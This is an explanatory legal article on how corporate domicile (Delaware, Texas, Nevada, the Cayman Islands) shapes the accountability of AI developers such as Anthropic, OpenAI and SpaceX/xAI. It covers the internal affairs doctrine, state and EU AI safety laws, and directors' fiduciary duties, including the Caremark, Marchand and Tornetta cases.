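# Corporate Domicile and the Accountability of Companies Developing Advanced AI

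## What corporate domicile is and where AI developers are incorporated

Corporate domicile is the state or country where a company is incorporated, whether it was formed there or moved there later. The law of that place governs what duties directors owe the company and its shareholders, who can sue if directors breach those duties, what records investors may see, and whether a company's promise to serve the public is legally binding. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are Delaware corporations. SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, is a Texas corporation, and several large Chinese developers have parent companies in the Cayman Islands. Investors, lawyers and legislators disagree about whether a company can make itself harder to hold to account through its choice of domicile.

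### What incorporation creates

Founders incorporate by filing a short document, the charter, with a state office. The filing creates a legal person that can own property, sign contracts, borrow money and go to court in its own name. The company is responsible for its own debts, so shareholders ordinarily risk only the money paid for their shares. The charter also sets which classes of shares the company may issue and how many votes each carries.

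Corporate law divides power among shareholders, directors and officers. Shareholders elect the directors and vote on a few fundamental changes, such as a merger, an amendment to the charter or a change of domicile. The directors, acting together as the board, run the business or oversee those who do. They hire and dismiss the chief executive, issue shares and approve the largest transactions. The officers, who are the chief executive and other senior managers, handle the rest under authority from the board. At an AI developer, the officers would normally decide whether to release a new model, and the board could overrule them. Shareholders who think the release reckless cannot order the company to stop, but they can vote for other directors at the next election or, in some circumstances, sue.

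In a founder-led company, one person may fill all of these roles. The cover of SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026), which registered the company's shares for public sale, names Musk as founder, chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. SpaceX's Class B shares carry ten votes each, against one for each Class A share offered to the public, and Class B holders elect a majority of the board. Lawyers call such stock super-voting shares, and a person with enough votes to direct the company a controlling shareholder. Other investors in a company with a controlling shareholder cannot vote the board out, so they depend more heavily on the legal duties that the domicile imposes.

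### Domicile, headquarters, listing and tax residence

A company's domicile can differ from the place where it works. Anthropic's domicile is Delaware, where it is only required to keep a registered agent, someone who accepts legal papers on its behalf. Its headquarters are in San Francisco, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026), and it has a place of business wherever else it keeps staff or equipment. Its shares have traded on Nasdaq since November 19, 2026, so it must follow Nasdaq's rules and federal securities law, as it would if it were a Nevada company. Tax residence is also a separate matter. Federal tax law treats a company organized in any US state as domestic, so Delaware and Texas companies have the same status under it, while California can tax the income Anthropic earns in California. Delaware charges a yearly franchise tax for the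 charter itself.

SpaceX is a Texas corporation with its main offices at Starbase, Texas, and it applied to list its shares on Nasdaq Texas as well as on the main Nasdaq exchange. These ties to Texas can be legally useful because the state lets a nationally listed company tighten the rules for shareholder proposals only if it has its headquarters there or a listing on a Texas exchange. *Choosing Your Corporate Home*, by Santistevan, Mencher and Dunshee, explains this rule in its comparison of the three leading states.

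A company can also change its domicile without moving anything else. Verdict's *Meta considers reincorporation in Texas or other states* (2025) reports that when Meta discussed leaving Delaware for Texas, a spokesperson confirmed that its headquarters would stay in Menlo Park, California, and declined to comment on the incorporation.

### The internal affairs doctrine

Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of a company's domicile governs relations among the company, its directors and its shareholders, no matter where the company does business or is sued. A California court hearing a claim that Anthropic's directors had breached their duties to the company would therefore apply Delaware law. The doctrine does not cover a company's dealings with outsiders such as customers, employees and regulators.

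The US Supreme Court gave the usual justification in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), which is that a company might face conflicting demands if more than one state could regulate these relations. In practice, the rule lets founders choose their corporate law. No state requires founders to live, hire or sell within its borders before they incorporate there, and every other state will let the company operate once it registers and pays a fee. Founders in San Francisco can file remotely in Delaware, Nevada or Texas, and the chosen state's corporate law will still apply when the company operates elsewhere.

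States have a financial reason to attract incorporations. Franchise tax supplies roughly 30% of Delaware's operating budget, according to *Is “DExit” real?*, an analysis by Hoggatt, Litowitz and other lawyers at A&O Shearman. With that much revenue at stake, Delaware's legislature pays close attention when companies threaten to leave, and it amended the state's corporate statute in both 2024 and 2025 as complaints mounted.

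### Why Delaware became the usual choice

Delaware has led in incorporations for more than a century. In the late nineteenth century, companies preferred to incorporate in New Jersey, and Delaware modeled its 1899 statute on New Jersey's permissive one. When New Jersey tightened its law in 1913, companies moved to Delaware.

Companies have stayed in Delaware largely because of its Court of Chancery, which hears corporate disputes without juries, before judges who know the field. The state constitution requires political balance among the judges, and in an urgent case the court can rule within days or weeks. Lawyers can often use its precedents to predict how a new dispute will end, and Santistevan and colleagues regard that predictability as valuable even where another state's statute offers directors more protection on paper. Delaware law is also familiar, since merger agreements and financing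 documents across the country follow it, and some companies from other states choose it for their merger contracts. Hoggatt and colleagues put Delaware's share of the Fortune 500 at about 67%, and of 2024's initial public offerings (IPOs, in which a company first sells shares to the public) at more than 80%.

The same court is also the main reason some companies have left Delaware. In January 2024 its chief judge, Kathaleen McCormick, struck down a $56 billion pay package that Tesla's shareholders had approved for Musk. Musk told other founders never to incorporate in Delaware, and SpaceX became a Texas corporation two weeks after the ruling. Tesla had also moved to Texas by the time the Delaware Supreme Court restored the pay package in December 2025. The ruling does not explain all of Musk's decisions, because some came well before it. According to Fox Business' *Elon's exodus*, xAI was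 a Nevada corporation from its founding in March 2023, and X (formerly Twitter) and the Boring Company moved to Nevada that spring.

### How a company reincorporates

A company usually changes its domicile, or reincorporates, by conversion. The board adopts a plan, the shareholders vote on it, and the company files papers in both the old state and the new one. The company remains the same legal person, with the same contracts, assets and debts, but the new state's law now governs its directors. Some companies instead merge into a shell company they have set up in the new state.

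Shareholders who object to a company's move to another state can sue, but a 2025 case made such suits much harder to win. In *Maffei v. Palkon*, investors challenged a board's decision to move from Delaware to Nevada, arguing that the directors and the controlling shareholder were seeking protection from future lawsuits. The Court of Chancery held that the defendants would have to prove the move was entirely fair, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed. It found that protection against lawsuits nobody had yet brought was too speculative to count as a personal benefit. It therefore applied the business judgment rule, which presumes that directors acted in good faith and with adequate information. A court might rule differently if a company moved to escape a pending suit.

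The outcome of the shareholder vote depends heavily on who owns the shares. Michael Dell held 78% of the votes at Dell Technologies when its shareholders approved a move to Texas in June 2026. In the same month, Archer Aviation, an aircraft maker, asked its shareholders to approve the same move and received 30.82% support. Jetley and Mulford, who track such moves for the consulting firm Analysis Group, report both cases in *DExit Trends*. Samsara, a software company whose two founders held 77% of the votes, moved to Nevada by written consent, without a shareholder meeting. Moving is easier still for a private company, as it was for SpaceX in 2024, because it doesn't have to campaign for votes in public.

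Departures from Delaware remain uncommon. Jetley and Mulford counted 33 public companies worth at least $250 million that left between January 2024 and July 1, 2026, and five that moved in. There were 3,579 listed US companies of that size. Mondaq's *Reincorporation Considerations*, which also covers smaller companies, found about 60 changes of domicile since January 2024. Around half were moves out of Delaware and around 30% were moves into it, some from the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands.

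Delaware corporations made up 87% of large US IPOs in the first half of 2026 by number but only 7% by market value, almost entirely because SpaceX, an AI developer, went public as a Texas corporation at about $1.77 trillion. Delaware's share by value should rise again in the second half because Anthropic, another AI developer, is incorporated in Delaware and sold its shares in November at a price that valued it at about $1.1 trillion on shares outstanding, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

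### Where the main AI developers are incorporated

The table describes each main developer's parent company as of the date in the last column. A public benefit corporation (PBC), Delaware's form of benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh the interests of investors, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public benefit.

| Developer | Parent company and legal form | Domicile | Stock listing | Voting control | As of |
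| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Anthropic, PBC; public benefit corporation | Delaware | Nasdaq | Seven co-founders, 50.1% of votes on general matters; Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors | November 2026 |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Group PBC; public benefit corporation | Delaware | None | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director | November 2026 |
| xAI | Space Exploration Technologies Corp.; ordinary corporation | Texas | Nasdaq; also applied to Nasdaq Texas | Elon Musk, about 85% of votes | June 2026 |
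| Google DeepMind | Alphabet Inc.; ordinary corporation | Delaware | Nasdaq | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, 52.7% of votes | June 2026 |
| Meta | Meta Platforms, Inc.; ordinary corporation | Delaware (July 2026) | Nasdaq | Mark Zuckerberg, about 60.6% of votes | October 2026 |
| Microsoft | Microsoft Corporation; ordinary corporation | Washington | Nasdaq | No controlling shareholder | July 2026 |
| Mistral | Mistral AI; simplified joint-stock company (SAS) | France | None | Founders and private investors | 2025 |
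| Alibaba | Alibaba Group Holding Limited; exempted company | Cayman Islands | New York and Hong Kong | Partnership of senior managers nominates a majority of directors | 2025 |
| Tencent | Tencent Holdings Limited; exempted company | Cayman Islands | Hong Kong | No majority shareholder | 2025 |
| Baidu | Baidu, Inc.; exempted company | Cayman Islands | Nasdaq and Hong Kong | Robin Li, through super-voting shares | 2025 |
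| DeepSeek | Hangzhou DeepSeek; limited liability company | Mainland China | None | Founder Liang Wenfeng | 2025 |

Of the six American companies, only Microsoft has no controlling person or body. Control of the other five came about in different ways. Musk holds 85.1% of the votes at SpaceX, according to a company filing reported by Reuters and relayed in Next Wave Wire's *SpaceX IPO Filing Drops* (2026). CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg owned 13.4% of Meta in October 2026 but cast more than four times that share of the votes. Meta is creating the non-voting stock to raise money for AI without diluting his majority, and Zuckerberg refused to support a clause that would have ended the arrangement on events such as his death or departure from the company.

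Anthropic's founders exercise their 50.1% of the votes through one special share, held by a company of their own. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each continuing founder has one vote on how to cast the whole block. No single founder can therefore control the vote at Anthropic as Musk can at SpaceX, but public investors cannot outvote the controlling block at either company.

The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI without holding a majority of its stock. When the company finished its restructuring in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the equity and Microsoft roughly 27%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, but the Foundation alone appoints the directors and can replace them at any time. The Foundation and the company are both headquartered in California and domiciled in Delaware, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure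 tests AI's loyalties*, so the attorneys general of both states took part in the negotiations over the restructuring.

None of the American developers appears to have changed domicile in 2026. Twelve large public companies left Delaware in the first half of the year, seven for Texas and five for Nevada, but no developer in the table was among them. Jetley and Mulford also list the ten largest moves from any state since January 2022. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are not on that list, though any of them would have topped it. The ballot for Alphabet's June 2026 meeting, itemized in Quartr's *Alphabet (GOOG) Proxy filing summary* (2026), had no proposal to reincorporate. It did have shareholder proposals on equal voting and on the board's oversight of AI, all of which failed. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported that Anthropic told investors in its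 IPO filing that it would remain a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. The notable change of the year was xAI's acquisition, which gave it a Texas parent that is not a benefit corporation. xAI itself started as a Nevada benefit corporation and later gave up that status.

The stability of these companies' domiciles so far is weak evidence of how easily they could move. A founder with most of the votes and a willing board can reincorporate a company in another state even if every other shareholder objects, and after *Maffei* a Delaware court will usually let the decision stand. Microsoft, by contrast, would have to persuade many investors. Santistevan and colleagues report that large institutions have often opposed such moves, and that the advisory firms many funds rely on for recommendations have generally opposed them too.

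### Four questions about accountability

If a developer releases a model against the advice of its safety staff and serious harm follows, what happens next depends partly on four questions of corporate law.

The directors may have had a duty to inform themselves about the danger before they approved the release, or to have a system for hearing warnings about such dangers. The standard for holding them liable for damages if they did neither varies from state to state.

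The company can sue to enforce the duty, but the directors who made the mistake decide whether it does. A shareholder may be able to sue in the company's place, and the law of the company's domicile sets the conditions. Some states require a minimum shareholding that few investors in a trillion-dollar company could meet.

A shareholder who suspects that the board ignored a warning needs access to board meeting minutes, and perhaps emails, to show it.

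Directors of an ordinary corporation owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, so a member of the public injured by the company's AI model has to rely on other law. Directors of a public benefit corporation must also weigh that person's interests, but in Delaware only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue them for failing to, as CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026) explains.

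## Which rules follow the place of incorporation and which follow the business

A person harmed by an AI model relies mainly on rules that apply to the developer wherever it is incorporated. If a chatbot gave a user in Ohio dangerous medical advice, an Ohio court would probably apply Ohio's negligence and product liability law, whether the developer was incorporated in Delaware, Texas or the Cayman Islands. If an engineer in San Francisco was fired for warning about the model, California employment law would cover the dismissal. Investors who bought shares because of a false statement about the model's safety could sue under federal securities law, which applies because the company sold its shares to the American public. But the law of the place of incorporation governs claims that the directors breached their duties to the company when they approved the model's release.

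### Where the line falls

Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the place of incorporation governs board duties, shareholder votes and suits on the company's behalf. Most other rules depend on what the company does and where. Consumer protection law generally depends on where the customer is, and employment law on where the employee works. US export controls apply to chips, software and technical data that leave the country, and they also bind anyone in the United States and any company formed under American law. A developer that moved its charter to the Cayman Islands but kept its laboratories in California would still have to obey those controls.

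Domicile does affect where outsiders can sue a company and sometimes who pays them. Under *Daimler AG v. Bauman*, a 2014 US Supreme Court decision, a plaintiff can ordinarily bring any claim against a company in its state of incorporation or the state of its principal place of business. Elsewhere, the claim needs some connection to the state. Anthropic therefore has two such states, Delaware and California, while SpaceX has only Texas. If a developer went bankrupt after a disaster, most American courts would look to the law of its domicile to decide whether victims could collect from a parent company or a controlling shareholder.

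Which rules depend on domicile can also change. Federal rules now determine which shareholder proposals a listed company must put to a vote, wherever it is incorporated. The Securities and Exchange Commission is preparing to return that oversight to the states, according to Law360's *Investors Wary Of State Shareholder Proposal Retrenchment*. The law of the domicile would then matter much more to shareholders who want a vote on AI safety.

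### California's section 2115 and *VantagePoint*

California has tried to override the doctrine for companies that operate mainly within its borders. Section 2115 of its Corporations Code applies to an out-of-state corporation if more than half of its business is in California and people with California addresses hold more than half of its voting stock. The business test averages California's share of the company's property, payroll and sales. According to the text published by FindLaw, current as of January 2026, a company that meets both conditions must follow California's rules instead of its domicile's on electing and removing directors, the care directors must take, mergers, and shareholders' access to records.

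In *VantagePoint Venture Partners 1996 v. Examen, Inc.* (2005), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to apply California's section 2115. Examen, a software company incorporated in Delaware, had agreed to merge with a subsidiary of Reed Elsevier. VantagePoint owned 83.4% of Examen's preferred stock but had only about 13.5% of the votes when preferred and common shareholders voted together. Delaware law and Examen's charter required only that combined vote. California law would have given the preferred shareholders a separate vote, which VantagePoint could have used to block the merger. Examen sued in Delaware, and VantagePoint then sued in California. The California judge waited for the Delaware trial court, which ruled for Examen. The merger closed while VantagePoint's appeal was pending.

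Holland affirmed the ruling partly because a company might meet California's conditions one year and fail them the next as its sales shifted or its shares changed hands, leaving directors and investors unsure which law applied to them. He also reasoned that the US Constitution requires courts to apply the domicile's law in all but the rarest cases. That argument is less secure because a Delaware court's reading of the federal Constitution does not bind California's courts. In *Wilson v. Louisiana-Pacific Resources* (1982), a California appeals court had upheld section 2115 and made a Utah corporation let shareholders pool all their votes behind one candidate for director.

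Holland replied that a later California panel had questioned *Wilson*, and that the California Supreme Court had cited Delaware's view of the doctrine with approval. Even so, Kirkland & Ellis' *Delaware Supreme Court Holds California Corporate Long-Arm Statute Violates Internal Affairs Doctrine* (2005) advised investors that the question was not completely settled for private companies. A California lawyer writing on JD Supra doubted that the state's courts would follow Delaware.

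Among the leading AI developers, the dispute now matters mainly to OpenAI, because section 2115 exempts companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange or Nasdaq. Anthropic gained that exemption when it went public. After OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, its California-based foundation and Microsoft, based in Washington state, each held about a quarter of the equity, so whether Californians hold a majority depends on the addresses of the remaining investors and employees. OpenAI also sells worldwide, which makes the business test harder to meet. If it met both tests, a shareholder could ask a California court to enforce California's inspection rights, and the court would have to choose between *Wilson* and *VantagePoint*.

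### Texas's law on proxy advisers

Texas has also passed a law that affects companies from other states by regulating the firms that advise their shareholders. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, the two dominant proxy advisers, advise pension funds and other investors on how to vote at company meetings. Their advice can affect a company's domicile. According to A&O Shearman's *Beyond DExit* (2026), Texas Capital Bancshares lost a vote on moving from Delaware to Texas in April 2026 after both firms opposed the plan, and the company largely blamed their influence.

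The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2337*, passed in 2025, requires an adviser that considers environmental, social or other nonfinancial factors to tell clients that its advice is not solely in shareholders' financial interest, send that notice to the company, and post a disclosure on the front page of its website. The same duties apply if the adviser departs from the board's recommendation on a shareholder proposal without providing a written economic analysis. If a SpaceX shareholder proposed an independent audit of xAI's models and the board opposed it, an adviser that supported the audit would have to estimate the audit's effect on clients' investment returns or label its advice as not purely financial.

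The law covers advice about any public company that is organized in Texas, has its principal place of business there or has proposed to become a Texas entity. SpaceX is organized and based in Texas, so the law would still cover advice about it if it reincorporated in Delaware but kept its main offices at Starbase. The law would cover advice about Meta as soon as Meta asked shareholders to approve reincorporating in Texas, even if its headquarters stayed in California.

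It is hard to say whether this law belongs with the rules that follow the place of incorporation or with those that follow the business. The Texas Attorney General's *Defendant's Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) defended it as consumer protection for shareholders who pay for advice. A consumer protection law would be expected to depend on where the customers are, but this one depends on whether the company the advice is about has ties to Texas. It would cover advice about such a company that a California firm sold to an Ohio pension fund. If Texas instead defended the law as corporate regulation, the internal affairs doctrine would support applying it to companies incorporated in Texas but not to those merely headquartered there.

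Glass Lewis, a Delaware company based in California, argues in its complaint (2025) that the law violates the dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional limit on state laws that burden interstate trade. Both firms also argue that Texas is penalizing speech that disagrees with management. The speech argument has drawn more attention, according to A&O Shearman's *Proxy Advisory Firms Under Siege* (2026).

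In August 2025 a federal judge barred the Texas attorney general from enforcing the law against either firm. Texas dropped its appeal that November, according to The Climate Litigation Database's docket for *Glass, Lewis & Co. v. Paxton*. The injunction was still in place in late November 2026, but the court had not made a final ruling on whether the law is constitutional. The order does not protect other advisers or stop private plaintiffs from suing, according to Cooley's *Court Issues Preliminary Injunction for the Texas Proxy Advisor Law*.

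The new Texas attorney general may be less willing to defend the law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won the office in November 2026. Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas* reports that the incoming attorney general and governor have both promised more consumer protection. Stricter consumer rules would apply to both Anthropic's and SpaceX's sales in Texas, whereas a change to the state's corporate statute would affect only companies incorporated there.

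### What triggers the AI safety laws

California, New York and the European Union have each passed laws aimed at developers of powerful AI models, and none of these laws applies only to companies incorporated where it was passed.

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) took effect in January 2026 and applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. That figure includes the revenue of companies under common control, so a large group cannot avoid these duties by placing its model in a small subsidiary. For xAI, it includes SpaceX's revenue. The statute has no clause limiting it to models built or used in California, although a court would presumably require some link to the state, such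 as customers or staff.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident such as a model helping to create a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, and send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally.

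SB 53 also requires large developers to let employees who work on safety risks raise concerns anonymously, and to share those concerns with officers and directors at least once a quarter. These duties are the same whether a developer is incorporated in Texas or Delaware, but the law of the state of incorporation determines whether directors who ignored a concern are liable to the company.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) limits the RAISE Act to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, which may make the law easier to defend against a Commerce Clause challenge. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Polk. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. An earlier version covered only models that cost more than $100 million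 to train, but lawmakers replaced that test with California's thresholds, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

New York will also require large developers to name their owners. A private company must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more, but a public company only has to list those with 50% or more. Anthropic's stock listing therefore reduced what it will have to disclose to New York about its owners, while reincorporating in Nevada would not have. Little information is lost in practice, because federal securities law already requires disclosure of large holdings in listed companies.

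Neither state law counts a fall in the value of a company's stock as property damage. If a model caused a disaster, the laws would address the deaths and destroyed property, but shareholders would have to rely on corporate and securities law for their own losses.

Under *Article 2*, the EU AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. The duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Models with systemic risk carry more duties, and any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to be in this category. Providers outside the EU generally need an authorized representative there. Mondaq's *A practical guide to the extraterritorial reach of the AI Act* describes this role as crucial. An American company would need a representative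 whether it was incorporated in Delaware or the Cayman Islands. Article 2 excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, so a developer that kept a model in its own laboratories might have no duties under the Act for that model. Under SB 53, a large developer would still have to report on the catastrophic risks of using the model internally.

### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override the state laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states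 from regulating AI development but let them enforce general laws against fraud and consumer harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill in June 2026 that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. In return, large developers would have to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Congress does not appear to have passed the bill by early December 2026. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and Lau and colleagues think it is unclear what the party will do about AI.

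The draft sets its thresholds by revenue and the power of a developer's models, so domicile would not affect who has to comply. A freeze on state AI laws would leave directors' duties under Delaware or Texas law in place. If Congress blocked SB 53 and the RAISE Act without replacing them, corporate law would be a larger share of the remaining checks on developers.

### What a change of domicile would alter

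The table assumes that a Delaware AI developer changes its domicile but keeps its American offices, customers, shareholders and stock listing.

| Rule | Main trigger | Move to Nevada or Texas | Move to the Cayman Islands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directors' duties, shareholder votes and suits on the company's behalf | Incorporation | Changes | Changes |
| Shareholders' liability for the company's debts | Usually incorporation | May change | May change |
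| Product liability, consumer protection and employment law | Place of the injury, customer or workplace | No change | No change |
| California's SB 53 | Computing power and revenue | No change | No change |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same thresholds, plus a model developed, deployed or operating in New York | No change | No change |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Placing a model on the EU market | No change | No change |
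| Export controls | The technology, its destination and the people or companies involved | No change | Little change while the company operates in the US |
| Federal securities disclosure | US share sale or listing | No change | Little change, since a company with mostly American shareholders and management cannot use the lighter rules for foreign issuers |
| Texas's SB 2337 | Texas charter, headquarters or proposed move | Would cover advice on a move to Texas; injunction protects ISS and Glass Lewis from the attorney general | No change |

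### Whether outside regulation makes domicile unimportant

One can argue from these rules that domicile matters little to the public. A developer cannot avoid California's or Europe's AI safety law by reincorporating in another state. To escape those laws, it would have to give up valuable customers and perhaps move its staff. Corporate law was never designed mainly to protect people outside the company. Regulators can also demand disclosures from a company whose founder controls most of the votes. Musk's voting majority at SpaceX, for example, does not let him exempt the company from SB 53. On this view, people worried about dangerous AI should work on better safety laws and leave the competition between Delaware and Texas to investors.

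The main reply is that these laws leave many of the most important decisions to the company. SB 53 requires a large developer to write a safety framework and follow it, but lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. The state does not approve models before release. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. If two companies received the same warning from their safety staff, one could therefore delay its model and the other release it without either breaking the law. The officers and directors make that choice, and the law of the company's domicile determines whether shareholders can hold them responsible for it.

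Regulators also depend on the companies for much of their information. California receives only summaries of internal risk assessments, and developers can redact trade secrets from what they publish. SB 53's special whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who discovered a danger in other work would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

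Penalties are small for companies of this size. Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53's publication and reporting rules. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than a millionth of Anthropic's value at its IPO. Under New York's RAISE Act, the state's attorney general can seek up to $3 million for each repeat violation. The act doesn't give private citizens a right to sue, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact.

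Legislators could give regulators much of the information and resources they lack. New York will charge large developers for a dedicated office to administer its law, and the auditors in the June draft bill would see far more than California's regulators do now. Removing the board's discretion would be harder, because a legislature would have to set a limit on acceptable risk or require a regulator's approval before each release. Until one does, corporate law is among the few checks on a release that is lawful but reckless, and it is uncertain because shareholders may profit from the release while other people bear most of the risk.

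## What directors owe, and when they can be held liable

If a board approves a release that is lawful but reckless, shareholders may claim that the directors breached their fiduciary duties, the obligations of people who manage a business for others. Delaware, Nevada and Texas impose broadly similar duties. They differ more on when a director must pay damages for a breach.

### Care, loyalty and oversight

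The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide. A board considering a new AI model, for instance, should obtain the test results, leave time to discuss them and question the staff who ran the tests. Delaware courts find a breach only if directors were grossly negligent, meaning their conduct showed reckless indifference or fell far outside the bounds of reason. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held that Trans Union's directors had breached this duty by approving the company's sale after a two-hour meeting, without seeing any written analysis of the price.

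The duty of loyalty requires directors to put the company's interests ahead of their own. A director would breach it by steering a data-center contract to her own business at an inflated price. She would also breach it by acting in bad faith, for example by knowingly having the company break the law or deliberately ignoring a responsibility.

Delaware law treats the duty of oversight as part of the duty of loyalty. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious risks to their attention, and they must respond to the warnings it produces.

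Directors owe all of these duties to the corporation and its shareholders. The usual reason for excluding others is that employees, suppliers and lenders can protect themselves by contract, while shareholders receive only what remains after the company has paid everyone else. Many scholars add that directors who answered to everyone could defend almost any decision by pointing to some group that gained from it. The contract argument is weak for members of the public whom an AI model helps to injure, because they never had a chance to negotiate with the developer. Defenders of the traditional rule reply that injury law and regulation protect these people, but that protection depends on how strong those laws are.

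Directors may still choose to protect the public. Nevada's main statute on directors' duties, *NRS 78.138*, lets them consider the interests of "the community or of society," but nobody can sue them for failing to. Delaware directors can do the same if they reasonably connect the public's safety to the company's long-term interests, which is easy when a model might kill people and bring ruinous lawsuits. So no state's corporate law forces a board to release a model it believes is dangerous. Anthropic's and OpenAI's directors must consider the public's interests, because both companies are public benefit corporations.

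### How courts review a board's decision

Courts review most board decisions under the business judgment rule. A Delaware court will uphold any decision that had a rational business purpose unless the plaintiff shows that the directors had a conflict of interest, acted in bad faith or were grossly negligent in informing themselves. Courts defer partly because judges are not experts in running companies, and a risk that turned out badly can look foolish in hindsight. Directors who had to pay for honest mistakes might also become too cautious for shareholders, who can spread their money across many companies and absorb a failure at one. That last reason is less persuasive for AI safety, since people near a disaster cannot spread their risk in the same way.

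Delaware courts are much stricter when a controlling shareholder is on both sides of a deal. Under the entire fairness standard, the defendants must prove that both the process and the price were fair. The court looks at who proposed the deal, who set the timetable, whether anyone bargained on the company's behalf and what the other shareholders knew. SpaceX's purchase of xAI is the kind of deal that could face this review in Delaware, because Musk was on both sides.

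A company can also protect its directors from damages through exculpation, a charter clause that removes their liability for breaches of the duty of care. Delaware's legislature authorized these clauses in 1986, in section 102(b)(7) of its corporate statute, after *Van Gorkom* alarmed boards and their insurers. Nearly every large Delaware company has adopted one. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the clause cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith, improper personal benefits or certain unlawful dividends. Officers can get less protection, because a charter can shield them from shareholders' direct claims over a breach of care but not from claims on the company's behalf. A chief executive who was grossly negligent in recommending a dangerous release could therefore owe the company damages even if the directors who approved the release did not.

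### *Caremark* and *Marchand*

Delaware's oversight duty comes from a 1996 case about Caremark International, a health care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors for patient referrals. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent the violations. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, but he wrote that a board must try in good faith to make sure the company has an adequate reporting system. He also called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which a plaintiff could hope to win.

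In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach and set out two ways to breach the duty. Directors can completely fail to set up any reporting system, or set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. In both cases, the plaintiff must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job. That knowledge makes the failure a breach of loyalty, so a charter clause cannot excuse it.

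*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made these suits somewhat easier to bring. Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company recalled all its products, laid off more than a third of its workers and had to take an investment that diluted its shareholders' stakes. According to the complaint, managers had been receiving positive listeria tests for years, but the board had no committee on food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report such results.

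Blue Bell's directors replied that the company had followed food safety regulations and that managers had discussed operations with the board. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed anyway. It reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and that managers' compliance with regulations did not show that the board itself had tried to monitor the risk. The court ruled only that the allegations, if true, justified a suit, and the case settled for $60 million before a trial. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers also owe a duty of oversight. At an AI developer, those officers could include the head of safety.

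### *Tornetta v. Musk*

Musk's quarrel with Delaware began with his pay at Tesla. In January 2018 Tesla's board offered him stock options in 12 blocks, each covering 1% of the company's shares. He would earn a block each time Tesla met a target for revenue or profit and reached a new market value, starting at $100 billion and rising in steps of $50 billion. Shareholders approved the plan with 73% of the votes cast, not counting those of Musk and his brother. That June a shareholder, Richard Tornetta, sued on Tesla's behalf, alleging that Musk had used his control over the board to get excessive pay.

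After a five-day trial, Chancellor McCormick ruled for Tornetta in January 2024. Musk had only 21.9% of the votes, but she found that he had controlled this transaction. He had sped up and slowed down the process at will, the directors had not bargained with him over the size of the grant, and nobody had properly compared it with pay at other companies. McCormick therefore required the defendants to prove that the plan was fair. They failed, and she canceled the whole plan. The shareholder vote did not prevent this because Tesla had not told shareholders about some directors' ties to Musk or about flaws in the process.

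Tesla held a second vote in June 2024 and sent shareholders a copy of McCormick's ruling. A majority of the disinterested shares present again supported the plan. McCormick refused to change her decision, partly because no Delaware court had ever let a defendant overturn a ruling with a vote held after the trial. She also awarded Tornetta's lawyers $345 million.

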